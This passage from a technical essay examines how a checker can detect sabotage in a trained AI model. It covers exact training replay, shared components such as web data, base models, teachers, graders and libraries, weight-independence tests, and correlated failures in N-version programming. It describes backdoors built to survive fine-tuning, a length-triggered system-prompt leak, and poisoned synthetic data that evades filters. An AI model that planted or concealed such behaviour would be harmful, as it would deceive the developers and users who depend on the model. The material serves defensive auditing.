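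Because of the slowdown and limited resources, Gensyn trained Open-1B on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B. A company competing to build the most capable model is unlikely to accept such a loss in performance for a whole run, though it might for a small reference model or for fine-tuning.

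Gensyn itself makes the claim to be first, and it has a commercial interest in that claim. Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing* describes a business built on reproducible AI, in which models settle bets on real-world events and anyone can rerun their decisions. Outsiders can test the technical claim by replaying steps, but they have less access to the replay software, RepOps, because it is proprietary.

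### Reproducing the chip's own arithmetic

Badash, Boneh and colleagues avoided the slowdown for the trainer by leaving the GPU's arithmetic unchanged. They worked out exactly how NVIDIA's matrix units add and round, then wrote a program that does the same on an ordinary processor. The trainer doesn't need to change anything, and the checker only needs to know which GPU the trainer used.

NVIDIA does not publish every detail of how its chips add numbers, so the researchers inferred the missing ones from test sums. To find out which numbers a chip adds together first, they gave it a group of huge numbers that cancel out, along with some tiny ones. If the chip adds the huge numbers to each other first, they cancel and the tiny numbers remain. If it adds the tiny numbers to the huge ones first, the tiny ones are lost to rounding. They found that NVIDIA's Ampere chips add the first eight products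 to the running total and then add the other eight, while the newer Hopper chips add all sixteen at once and keep one more binary digit.

The program's results matched the GPUs' bit for bit across 100,000 multiplications of random 16 × 16 matrices. It takes between 41 and 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an Apple processor. By rough arithmetic, one training step on the scale of Open-1B's would need about 220,000 such multiplications, or around four months on the same processor. Badash and colleagues say they have not optimized the program. They have not yet applied it to a complete model, and they say operations such as attention, a core part of language models, would need more work. For now, a checker could use it to test selected multiplications from a run, but not to repeat a whole run.

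### What an exact match proves

If the weights match and the checker's computer is sound, the declared data, code, settings and random numbers produced the suspect model. In that case, the trainer did not add secret examples, use a loss function other than the published one, edit the finished weights or replace the file.

An exact match does not rule out poison in the declared data. Open-1B's pretraining set contains 332 million documents, and about 80% of the text comes from the web. Gensyn relied mainly on filtering that the suppliers of that data had already done. If an outsider had slipped poisoned documents past that filtering, every replayed step would still match. An audit establishes only which documents the model learned from, although Donaghy and colleagues claim that it lets people be certain which biases may be present in the model.

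Repeating a run exactly also would not reveal whether the trainer chose the random numbers maliciously, because the repeat has to use the same numbers and would match either way.

The match also covers only the steps that the checker repeats. Gensyn's audit covers the pretraining of Open-1B, so it would not detect behavior added by later fine-tuning. It would also miss the compiler attack that Clifford and colleagues built, because that attack leaves the weights unchanged.

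A corrupted library can also pass the check if the trainer and the checker both use it. Gensyn's developers found an accidental example while building Open-1B. Their code for one part of the attention calculation returned a gradient of zero whenever it ran in 8-bit arithmetic. A checker who used the same code would have got the same zeros and an exact match. The developers found the fault because the gradients grew steadily larger during training, which a saboteur would try to avoid.

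### Why the checker should use different hardware and software

A checker who repeats the run with the trainer's own chips and software would reproduce the effects of any sabotage in them, just as recompiling a suspect compiler with itself can preserve a backdoor.

In bit-exact training, the developer fixes the order of every sum and the rounding of every operation, so two programs that share no code should still produce identical weights. This specification plays the same role for training that the C standard plays for compilers.

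Open-1B already allows much of this diversity in hardware. An attacker who had corrupted NVIDIA's chips would also need to corrupt Apple's and those of CPU makers, in a way that changed the weights identically. The software is less diverse, because all of these machines run RepOps. Someone outside Gensyn could fix this by writing a second version of RepOps from a full description of how its operations add and round. The second version could be far slower, as Wheeler's trusted compiler can be, because the checker could use it to replay only a sample of steps and confirm that RepOps computes what it should.

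A mismatch between two such systems would be strong evidence that something is wrong, but not necessarily sabotage. When Gensyn's developers added gradients on one device instead of using NVIDIA's communication software, the results differed by about one part in a hundred billion, which is enough to change the hash. As with the stray bytes in tcc, the checker would have to trace the difference to its cause.

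### Exactness against diversity

An exact repeat requires the same data, because changing a single document would change the weights throughout the network. A checker who suspects the data itself therefore has to give up the exact match and train a reference model on other data. That model will differ from the suspect model even if nothing was planted.

If the developer discloses the full recipe and the checker can afford to train both an exact repeat and a diverse model, the checker can use the repeat to establish that the recipe produced the suspect model, then use the diverse model to test the data. Most users of a proprietary model receive neither the data nor the code, so they can only compare it with a diverse model.

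## Finding out what the suspect and the reference share

A diverse reference model can expose planted behavior only if the reference does not have the same behavior. But developers use much of the same public text and free software, and they increasingly train on text generated by other companies' models, so one act of sabotage could plant the same behavior in models from different companies.

The checker should list everything that went into each model and mark the shared components. For each shared component, the checker asks whether an attacker could have tampered with it before both developers used it, and whether the planted behavior would survive later training. A shared test set that neither developer trained on, for example, cannot pass planted behavior to either model. The list also has to cover the data, code and teacher models behind any earlier model that wrote data, graded answers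 or supplied weights.

| Shared component | How one plant could reach both models | What the checker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | Someone publishes poisoned pages, and both developers collect them | Sources and collection dates |
| Curated datasets | Someone poisons a dataset that both developers download or buy | Names, versions and suppliers |
| Pretrained base | The supplier plants a backdoor, and both developers fine-tune the result | Where the starting weights came from |
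| Tokenizer | It carries little by itself, but it lets one model learn from another's token probabilities | Whether the two vocabularies match |
| Teacher models and synthetic data | A teacher with the planted behavior writes training examples for both | Every model that wrote or rewrote data |
| Graders | A grader with a hidden preference rewards both models for the same answers | Every model that scored or filtered answers |
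| Code libraries | A corrupted library alters both training runs | Software names and versions |
| Staff | One person works on both models, or one contractor supplies both developers | Who had access, and when |

A checker can avoid a shared library by choosing a reference from a developer with different training software. Overlapping staff leave no trace in the weights, so the checker has to rely on employment and contract records. Experiments are more useful for finding out whether the two models share a base model, training text or a teacher model.

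### A shared pretrained base

A planted behavior can reach both models most directly through a shared base model. The street-sign backdoor that Gu and colleagues planted survived retraining on Swedish signs. In language models, whether a backdoor survives later training depends largely on whether the attacker prepared for it.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) compares several backdoors after further fine-tuning on programming and mathematics problems. Two simple backdoors kept less than 30% of their effect in every model, and often none of it in the larger models. Another, P-Trojan, kept 99% to 100%. Its designers chose trigger tokens that align the backdoor's gradients with those of ordinary tasks, so a customer's benign fine-tuning does little to erase it.

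*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by the length of the input rather than by any particular word. When the input is the right length, the model reveals its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. The attack still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned to sort news articles, an unrelated task. The fine-tuned model sorted articles with 91.55% accuracy, against 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so its accuracy on this task did not reveal the backdoor.

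Safety training does not reliably remove backdoors either. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) cites models that Hubinger and colleagues built in 2024 to write vulnerable code when a trigger appeared. The backdoor stayed active after further training that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers.

A reference fine-tuned from the suspect model's own base cannot test that base. It can still test the suspect's fine-tuning, because behavior planted through the suspect's fine-tuning data would be absent from the reference. To test the base, the checker needs a separately pretrained reference.

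### Shared text from the web

Two developers who collect the same web pages may both collect an attacker's pages. Mixing in different private text gives them little protection, since Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the data. Developers filter their text differently, so a poisoned page might reach one model and not the other, but a checker cannot count on that.

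Wheeler's preference for old compilers suggests that a better precaution is to train the reference on text collected before the attacker is likely to have acted. An early cutoff also excludes text that the suspect model wrote. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that web text increasingly includes model output, so one model can learn from another without anyone intending it. But a reference trained on old text lacks information about recent events and will disagree with the suspect model for that reason alone.

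### Traits that pass through generated data

Text that one model wrote can change another model in ways that no reader would expect. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers give a model, the teacher, a system prompt saying that it loves cats, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining answers. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it answers "cat" much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

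Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on a shared starting point. Suppose the teacher and the student begin with the same weights, and one small training step on cat-loving text changes the teacher's weights by Δ. The student then takes a small step of size η toward the teacher's outputs on some unrelated input. In a simplified version of the argument, the student's weights change by approximately

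Δₛ = η JᵀJΔ

where the matrix J records how much each output changes when each weight changes. It follows that

Δ · Δₛ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore never goes against the teacher's change, Δ, whatever the input is about. Because Δ made the teacher more likely to answer "cat", the student's step tends to make the student more likely to answer "cat" too. The argument doesn't cover a student that started from different weights, because its weights don't correspond one to one with the teacher's.

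Cloud and colleagues' attempts across different base models mostly failed, as this explanation would suggest. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that a student built on Qwen scored close to zero after training on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o. If every such attempt failed, a checker could ignore shared teachers as long as neither the suspect nor the reference shared a base with the teacher. Several groups have since tested how consistently these attempts fail.

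### How robust the effect is on a shared base

In June 2026, Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves each pretrained weight matrix W₀ unchanged and learns a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B and A are narrow matrices, the rank r is their shared width, and α sets the size of the correction. Nief and colleagues found that the cat preference transferred most strongly at rank 8 and the owl preference at rank 64. Transfer weakened above and below these ranks, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights.

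The effect also depended on the system prompt. In one test at rank 32, a student fine-tuned under Qwen's default system prompt named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 12.9% with an empty prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) disputes the claim that the effect needs LoRA. Tang, Anand and Paulo fine-tuned all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and the preference passed to the student when they used plain gradient descent. It did not pass with AdamW, a widely used variant, at any of the eight learning rates they tried. The students that acquired the preference also became worse at predicting ordinary text. So LoRA is not necessary, but a developer who fine-tunes all the weights with AdamW, as is usual, may be less likely to pass on a trait.

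Sensitivity to the system prompt is less reassuring, because a reference could have the planted behavior without showing it in the checker's tests. Vo and colleagues found such a case while tracking a preference for owls across ten generations of Qwen2.5-7B. Each student was a fresh copy of the same base model, fine-tuned on number sequences that the previous student had written.

The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer to 20 questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first students and 21.1% in the tenth generation. The base model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers. With an empty system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but on all 20 questions the numbers they computed internally still differed from the base model's in the same direction as the teachers' did.

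Vo and colleagues picked two of their three teachers because unusually many of those teachers' number sequences passed the filter, so a typical teacher might pass on less. In another chain, the teacher mostly wrote words instead of numbers, and the preference died out. Still, the result shows that a harmless preference can last through ten generations when every model has the same base, which bears on the worry that planted behavior might pass from model to model as Thompson's code did. A checker who learns that an earlier model wrote some of the training data therefore has to look into that model's teachers as well.

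A trait may also change as it passes to the student. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher told to love emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald. The teacher and student had the same base model in all 900 evaluations. Some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 678 of them, and a closely related trait gained more in 508. A checker who looks only for the teacher's exact behavior could miss these changes.

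### Whether traits reach a model with a different base

Tang and colleagues paired teacher and student models that differed in starting weights, order of training data, training corpus, size or architecture. They counted a student as affected if it gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control student did. When teacher and student had the same base, 97% of Pythia students were affected, and the probability rose by 35.3 percentage points for the median affected student. When the starting weights and data order both differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points, though the probability rose by 61.1 points for one student. These shares come from sweeps over many training settings, some of which damaged the students' language ability, so they can't be used to predict how often transfer happens in ordinary use.

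Other experiments with different bases gave mixed results. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports number-sequence tests in both directions between Qwen and OLMo, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports one from Qwen to Llama, Meta's open model family. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tests whether a student can learn to count letters from a teacher's answers to general instructions. A student on the teacher's own base improved by 16.8 percentage points, and by 32.5 in the best setup.

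| Experiment | What the student learned from | Teacher and student | Result with a different base |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* | Number sequences | OLMo and Qwen, both directions | No transfer for cats, dogs or tigers |
| *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* | One million number sequences | Qwen to Llama | "Cat" in a few percent of answers, against none in 1,000 before training and 57% to 80% for a Qwen student |
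| Tang and colleagues | Number sequences | Pythia and OLMo, both directions | 14% of students affected |
| Tang and colleagues | Token probabilities | 30 pairs of different models | Transfer in 26 pairs |
| *Beyond Owls* | Answers to general instructions | Qwen to Nemotron | 9.5% accuracy, against 9.3% for the control |
| Draganov and colleagues | Short written answers | Gemma to Llama and Qwen | Target named in 12% to 96% of answers, against none for the controls |

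Number sequences pass little behavior, and often none, to a model with a different base. Token probabilities passed it on much more reliably. Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies the probability it would give to every possible next token. The two tokenizers have to agree on those tokens, so a shared tokenizer is one of the things to check for.

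Much of this signal is poorly hidden, because the teacher's probabilities include the one for the word "bear" itself. When Tang and colleagues used only the teacher's most likely tokens and left out the animal names, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M.

On-policy distillation is also the experiment here most like sharing a grader, because the teacher judges the student's text without writing any of it. Graders in ordinary training usually return one score per answer, which contains far less information than the teacher's full set of probabilities. A hidden preference would probably pass more slowly through such scores, but the risk is serious enough that the checker should list every model that graded both the suspect and the reference.

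### Poison that works across model families

The written answers in the last row of the table came from a deliberate attack. Draganov and colleagues had a teacher model, either Google's Gemma-3-12B or OpenAI's GPT-4.1, answer the 52,000 prompts in Alpaca, a public dataset of everyday instructions. They told the teacher to answer briefly and with a positive view of a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. They then removed every answer that alluded to the target, using about 100 word patterns and another model that rated each answer three times. The remaining data looks like it was made to teach a model to be brief. For example, the answer to a request to explain an API is "A software intermediary."

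Fine-tuning on these answers passed the preference to the student in most combinations of teacher, student and target. Draganov and colleagues then tried 11 ways of cleaning the data. One used a model that was told the target and exactly how the attack worked, and it flagged at most 5.8% of the examples. Having another model paraphrase every answer lowered the rate at which GPT-4.1 named Reagan as its favorite from 80% to 60%, and the rate for GPT-4.1 mini from 78% to 24%. The researchers call such reductions marginal. That understates the second one, but 24% is still far above the near-zero rate for models trained on clean data.

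In another version with a trigger, the students favored Catholicism more often when the prompt mentioned Reagan. The automated audits were much worse at detecting this conditional preference than the unconditional one. An attacker could therefore publish one dataset that gave models from several companies a hidden, conditional preference.

The attack's strength depended on the poisoned share of the data, unlike that of the backdoors Souly and colleagues studied. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, which is also 40% poisoned. That helps the checker, because this particular attack should have less effect if a shared synthetic dataset makes up only a small part of each model's fine-tuning data. Most of the experiments used entirely poisoned data, and all of them used simple preferences and short answers, so they are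 weaker evidence about complex secret loyalties.

Draganov and colleagues suggest that models pick up similar associations during pretraining, so the same subtle wording choices point all of them toward the same target. They have not identified which features of the text matter. If they are right, choosing a reference from a different model family won't solve the problem. The suspect and the reference also need to have learned from different teachers, at least where those teachers wrote ordinary prose.

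### Testing whether two sets of weights are related

A checker who has the weights of both models can test for a shared base directly. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) start from the null hypothesis that the two sets of weights are statistically independent:

H₀: θ₁ ⊥ θ₂

They treat only the initial weights as random. Two models with independent random initializations therefore satisfy the null hypothesis, whatever else they share.

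The tests rely on hidden units in a network layer having no natural order. Renumbering the units and moving their weights with them doesn't change the network's outputs. Random initialization makes every numbering equally likely, and ordinary fine-tuning preserves the numbering. Unit 17 in a fine-tuned model will therefore still resemble unit 17 in its base model, but not particularly unit 17 in an unrelated model.

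The simplest test measures the similarity s between the two models, then renumbers the first model's units at random T times and measures the similarity sₜ each time:

p = (1 + number of renumberings with sₜ ≥ s) / (T + 1)

A small p means that the original numbering matches unusually well, which is evidence of common ancestry. With 99 renumberings, the smallest possible value is 0.01. A faster test pairs each of the h units in one model with a similar unit in the other, then compares this pairing π with the original numbering:

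r = 1 − 6 Σᵢ(π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

r is 1 if every unit pairs with the unit of the same number, and it is usually close to zero for independent models. The test converts r into a p-value for each layer and combines the layers.

Zhu and colleagues applied these tests to all 210 pairs among 21 public models with the same architecture, and identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models, Llemma, started from Llama 2 and trained on 750 billion more tokens. They also confirmed that Miqu, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2. Comparing the models' outputs was less reliable. CodeLlama's outputs differed from Llama 2's more than those of some independently trained models did, even though Meta built CodeLlama from Llama 2.

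A dishonest supplier could defeat the tests by renumbering the units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues designed a more robust test that pairs the units twice, using two internal signals that any renumbering should change together, and checks whether the two pairings agree. This test has no mathematical guarantee, but it gave evenly spread values on 141 independent pairs and values close to zero on related pairs, which stayed very small after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch.

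To check for false alarms, Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-weight OLMo models on the same dataset, with different initial weights and a different data order. They ran the tests after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens. The faster test on the weights gave p-values between 0.64 and 0.82, as it should for independent models. The more robust version gave values from 0.027 to 0.81. The 0.027 is not alarming, because a value that low would turn up by chance in about a tenth of sets of four tests.

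The OLMo result also shows the limit of using these tests to check for sabotage. The two models were trained on the same documents, so a poisoned document in that dataset would have reached both, and the tests would still have classified them as independent. Zhu and colleagues also count two models as independent when one was trained on the other's outputs. A high p-value can show that the reference was not built from the suspect's weights, but not whether the two share data, teachers, graders or code.

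### Checking what developers declare

For most of the inventory, the checker relies on what developers say about their own models, and even an honest developer can be wrong. PolyPythia is a public collection of small models for studying how randomness affects training. According to its documentation, its three "weight-seed" models have the same data order as Pythia-160M but start from different random weights. Tang and colleagues wanted to use these models to test whether a shared initialization matters for subliminal learning, and first examined the weights saved early in training.

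Before the first training step, the weights of the "weight-seed" models differed from Pythia-160M's as much as independent random weights should. After that step they matched Pythia-160M's initial weights exactly, so something had reset them. Tang and colleagues confirmed that the finished models came from the reset weights by examining the rows of the vocabulary table that no training text uses. Training only shrinks these rows, and in the finished models they still pointed in almost exactly the same direction as after the reset. The "weight-seed" models also shared their data order with Pythia-160M. Certain other models were documented as sharing a data order but did not.

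Nothing suggests that anyone did this deliberately, but a checker who looked only at the first saved copy would have accepted the models as independent. Measuring the distance between the finished weights would not have exposed the error either, because by the end of training the "weight-seed" models were about as far from Pythia-160M as models trained on the data in a different order. The test by Zhu and colleagues should catch this, since models that start from the same weights tend to keep the same numbering. Nobody has reported trying it on these models.

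Tang and colleagues solved the problem by training new models with different initial weights, which is affordable for models with 160 million weights but very expensive for large ones. A checker who doesn't train new models can ask the reference's developer for intermediate copies of the weights, a list of datasets with their hashes, and the names of every model that wrote or graded training data. Open-1B's developers published much of this, but companies with proprietary models rarely do. When a developer can't or won't document a component, the checker should count it as shared.

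## Estimating how often separately built systems fail together

Listing the components two models share shows how one act of sabotage could reach both, but not how similarly the two behave in practice. Models with no known connection may still give the same wrong answers. Software engineers faced this problem decades ago, when they began running several versions of a program side by side and needed to know how often the versions would fail on the same input.

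### N-version programming

In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification. All the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority answer. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) dates the first experiments to the 1970s.

The method relies on versions built by separate teams failing independently. If they do, and each fails on a fraction p of inputs, two particular versions fail together on a fraction p² and a majority of three fails on about 3p². With p = 0.001, voting would cut failures from 1,000 per million inputs to about 3.

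Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe systems that already compared separately written programs. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Some engineers also wanted to make testing cheaper by running two versions on many inputs and accepting every answer on which the two agreed, without working out the right answers. A checker who clears a suspect model because it agrees with a reference makes the same assumption, that separately built systems rarely fail together.

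### The experiment of 1986

Knight and Leveson suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes on a hard problem even when they work separately. To test this, they asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read radar data, check 15 conditions, many of them geometric, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

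The programmers produced 27 versions, each of which had to pass 200 random tests. Every version got a different set of tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program, which had already passed several million tests. A version failed on an input if it crashed or got any of 241 intermediate and final results wrong.

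Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. Engineers call these coincidences common-mode failures. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. More than one student remembered that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is zero but forgot the 180-degree case. Every common fault that Knight and Leveson found in their first analysis involved versions from both universities, so contact between classmates cannot explain them.

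Knight and Leveson suggested that different programmers may go wrong in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others, or because compilers and tests catch most individual slips and leave the misconceptions that many people share. They doubted that an ambiguous specification was the cause, because they had already corrected the specification in light of an earlier experiment. They also warned that their result came from a single small problem and might not extend to others.

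### The dispute, and what voting still achieved

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the experiment's programming process was casual, its testing was inadequate, and a more rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six versions, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

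Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that counting identical faults does not test independence, because two different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of two programs, can make both fail on the same input. The UCLA group had not published the failure data that a test would need. The group's 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

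A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, then tested 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's. It also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. This account of the dispute comes from Knight and Leveson, but the critics had no comparable data to support their view.

Voting still improved reliability even though the versions did not fail independently. In the 1986 experiment, a single version failed on an average of 0.0007 of inputs and a majority of three failed on 0.00004, about 18 times less. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the majority would have failed on about 0.000001. In the NASA experiment, voting reduced the rate from 0.006 to 0.0002. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's review *Modeling software design diversity* (2001) likewise found clear evidence that several versions are more reliable than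 one, but no agreement on how much more.

### Why separate work does not give independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, model how programmers working separately can produce versions of a program that fail together. They treat each version as a random draw from all the versions that programmers might have written. The chance that such a version fails on input x is θ(x), which is higher for harder inputs.

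Two versions drawn separately fail independently on any one input, so the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². In use, the input also varies. Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The last step follows from the definition of variance. E[θ]² is the rate at which two versions would fail together if their failures were independent, and Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. A variance can't be negative, so the versions fail together at least that often. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard.

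Suppose that θ is 0.1 on a tenth of inputs and 0 on the rest. An average version then fails on 0.01 of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.01² = 0.0001 of inputs. They actually fail together on 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, ten times as often, and the difference of 0.0009 is the variance of θ. When one version fails, the input must have come from the hard tenth, where the other version fails 10% of the time instead of its average of 1%.

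In the same example, a majority of three versions fails on 0.0028 of inputs. That is better than the 0.01 for a single version, but far worse than the 0.0003 expected if the versions failed independently. Knight and Leveson's data show the same pattern.

Reliability and diversity can also conflict. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* considers versions of a program that improve through debugging, which may make them more alike. Something similar might happen when AI developers test their models on the same public benchmarks and fix the weaknesses they find.

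Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, apply similar reasoning to trained models. If a single training run gets input x wrong with probability q, then t models trained on independent samples of data all get x wrong with probability qᵗ. This holds for each input separately, but across all inputs, models that share no data still fail together on the hard ones more often than their average error rates suggest.

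Models that share a dataset can fail together more often. Cohen and colleagues distinguish errors caused by a run's random numbers from errors caused by the data. Retraining with fresh random numbers can correct the first kind, but it can't help when the data contains no examples of some rare group, because every run lacks the same information. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, only more data can make such joint errors rare. Poisoned data also affects every run, as Souly and colleagues showed with repeated runs.

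### Forcing versions to differ

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, every version comes from the same pool of programmers and methods, so the same inputs are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions built in deliberately different ways. If method A finds input x hard to the degree θ_A(x) and method B to the degree θ_B(x), then

P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

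The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs. It can be negative if each does well on inputs where the other does badly, and the versions then fail together less often than independent ones would.

Suppose each of two systems fails with probability 0.1 on its own hard tenth of the inputs and never elsewhere. If the two hard tenths do not overlap, the systems never fail together. If the tenths overlap by half, the systems fail together on 0.0005 of inputs, five times as often as independence predicts.

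Kelly, as described by Baudry and Monperrus, distinguished random diversity, which comes from letting independent teams work as they like, from enforced diversity, which comes from deliberately designing different algorithms or data structures. A checker who chooses a reference with a different architecture or training method is trying to enforce diversity. The equation shows that this can work, but only measurement can establish whether a particular difference changes which inputs are hard.

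### Programs written by AI

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, which are language models that can write and run code on their own. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five agent systems and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed 200 tests. Ron and colleagues then ran those 48 programs on one million random inputs.

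Again, most versions were good, and 27 never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if versions failed independently. Changing the agent system or language often did not prevent shared failures. Among pairs from different agent systems in which both versions failed at least once, 55% failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of the failing versions misjudged whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Ron and colleagues blame weaknesses in the specification for most of the errors. That seems right for another condition, which readers can interpret in two ways, but the circle mistake is a plain geometry error. Ron and colleagues also list overlap in the models' training data as a possible cause that their design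 cannot exclude.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. The worst single version failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on 419. Voting removed the unusual mistakes, but it couldn't correct the circle mistake when at least two members of a group made it.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks. Twelve models solved 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers measured how much of the possible benefit from voting the programs achieved:

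effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability of one program) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of one program)

Groups of three programs had an effectiveness of 0.43, and groups of five had 0.44. With five programs, the average chance of solving a problem completely rose from 0.88 to 0.91. Groups built from one model had an effectiveness below 0.3. Mixing models reduced the correlation more than mixing languages or prompts did, which suggests that the choice of model matters most for diversity. Nogueira and colleagues also read some of the faulty programs and found that even programs that failed different tests often had the same underlying error.

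### Wrong answers that models share

Models also share mistakes outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer, average over pairs | Rate for random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
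| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

The rate of agreement expected by chance is too low a baseline for unconnected models, because exam questions often include one especially tempting wrong answer that both models could choose. Comparing pairs of models with each other is more informative. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, pairs with the same base architecture agreed on wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often than other pairs, and pairs from the same company about 7 points more often. The most accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

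*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured how forecasting errors correlate across models from different companies. GPT-4o (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet (Anthropic) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) estimated probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Excluding questions that had likely appeared in the training data with their answers left the correlation at 0.78. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

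Some of this correlation does not reflect a shared flaw, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. Spiro suggests that overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback, and similar architectures also contribute, but the study cannot separate these causes. Newer models have since replaced the three models it tested, but if accurate models tend to share more errors, as Kim and colleagues found, the replacements may not be any more independent.

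### How many independent models a group is worth

A checker can convert a correlation into an effective number of independent models. Suppose that N models make errors of the same typical size, with variance σ², and that every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

With n fully independent models it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

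*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The copies bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding copies barely helps, because N_eff can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.43 here. The groups tested ranged from 5 to 40 copies, and none was clearly more accurate than a single copy.

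Mixing models from four families lowered the correlation to 0.40, which makes a group of ten equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. Spiro's three commercial models, with a correlation of 0.77, are equivalent to about 1.2. The formula is exact for averages of errors like these but only approximate for majority votes.

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference optimization, a stage of fine-tuning that moves a model toward answers that people or a grader prefer. In Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released copies from before and after this stage, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. These figures compare copies of one model, so they are weaker evidence about why models from different companies make similar errors. The questions also came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions,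 which may have raised the correlation because all the models had been trained on text containing the same misconceptions.

### Shared mistakes and shared plants

None of these experiments involved a saboteur. The students in 1986 made the same mistakes because they all found the same parts of the problem hard. So even if the suspect and the reference share many errors, that alone is no reason to conclude that they share planted behavior.

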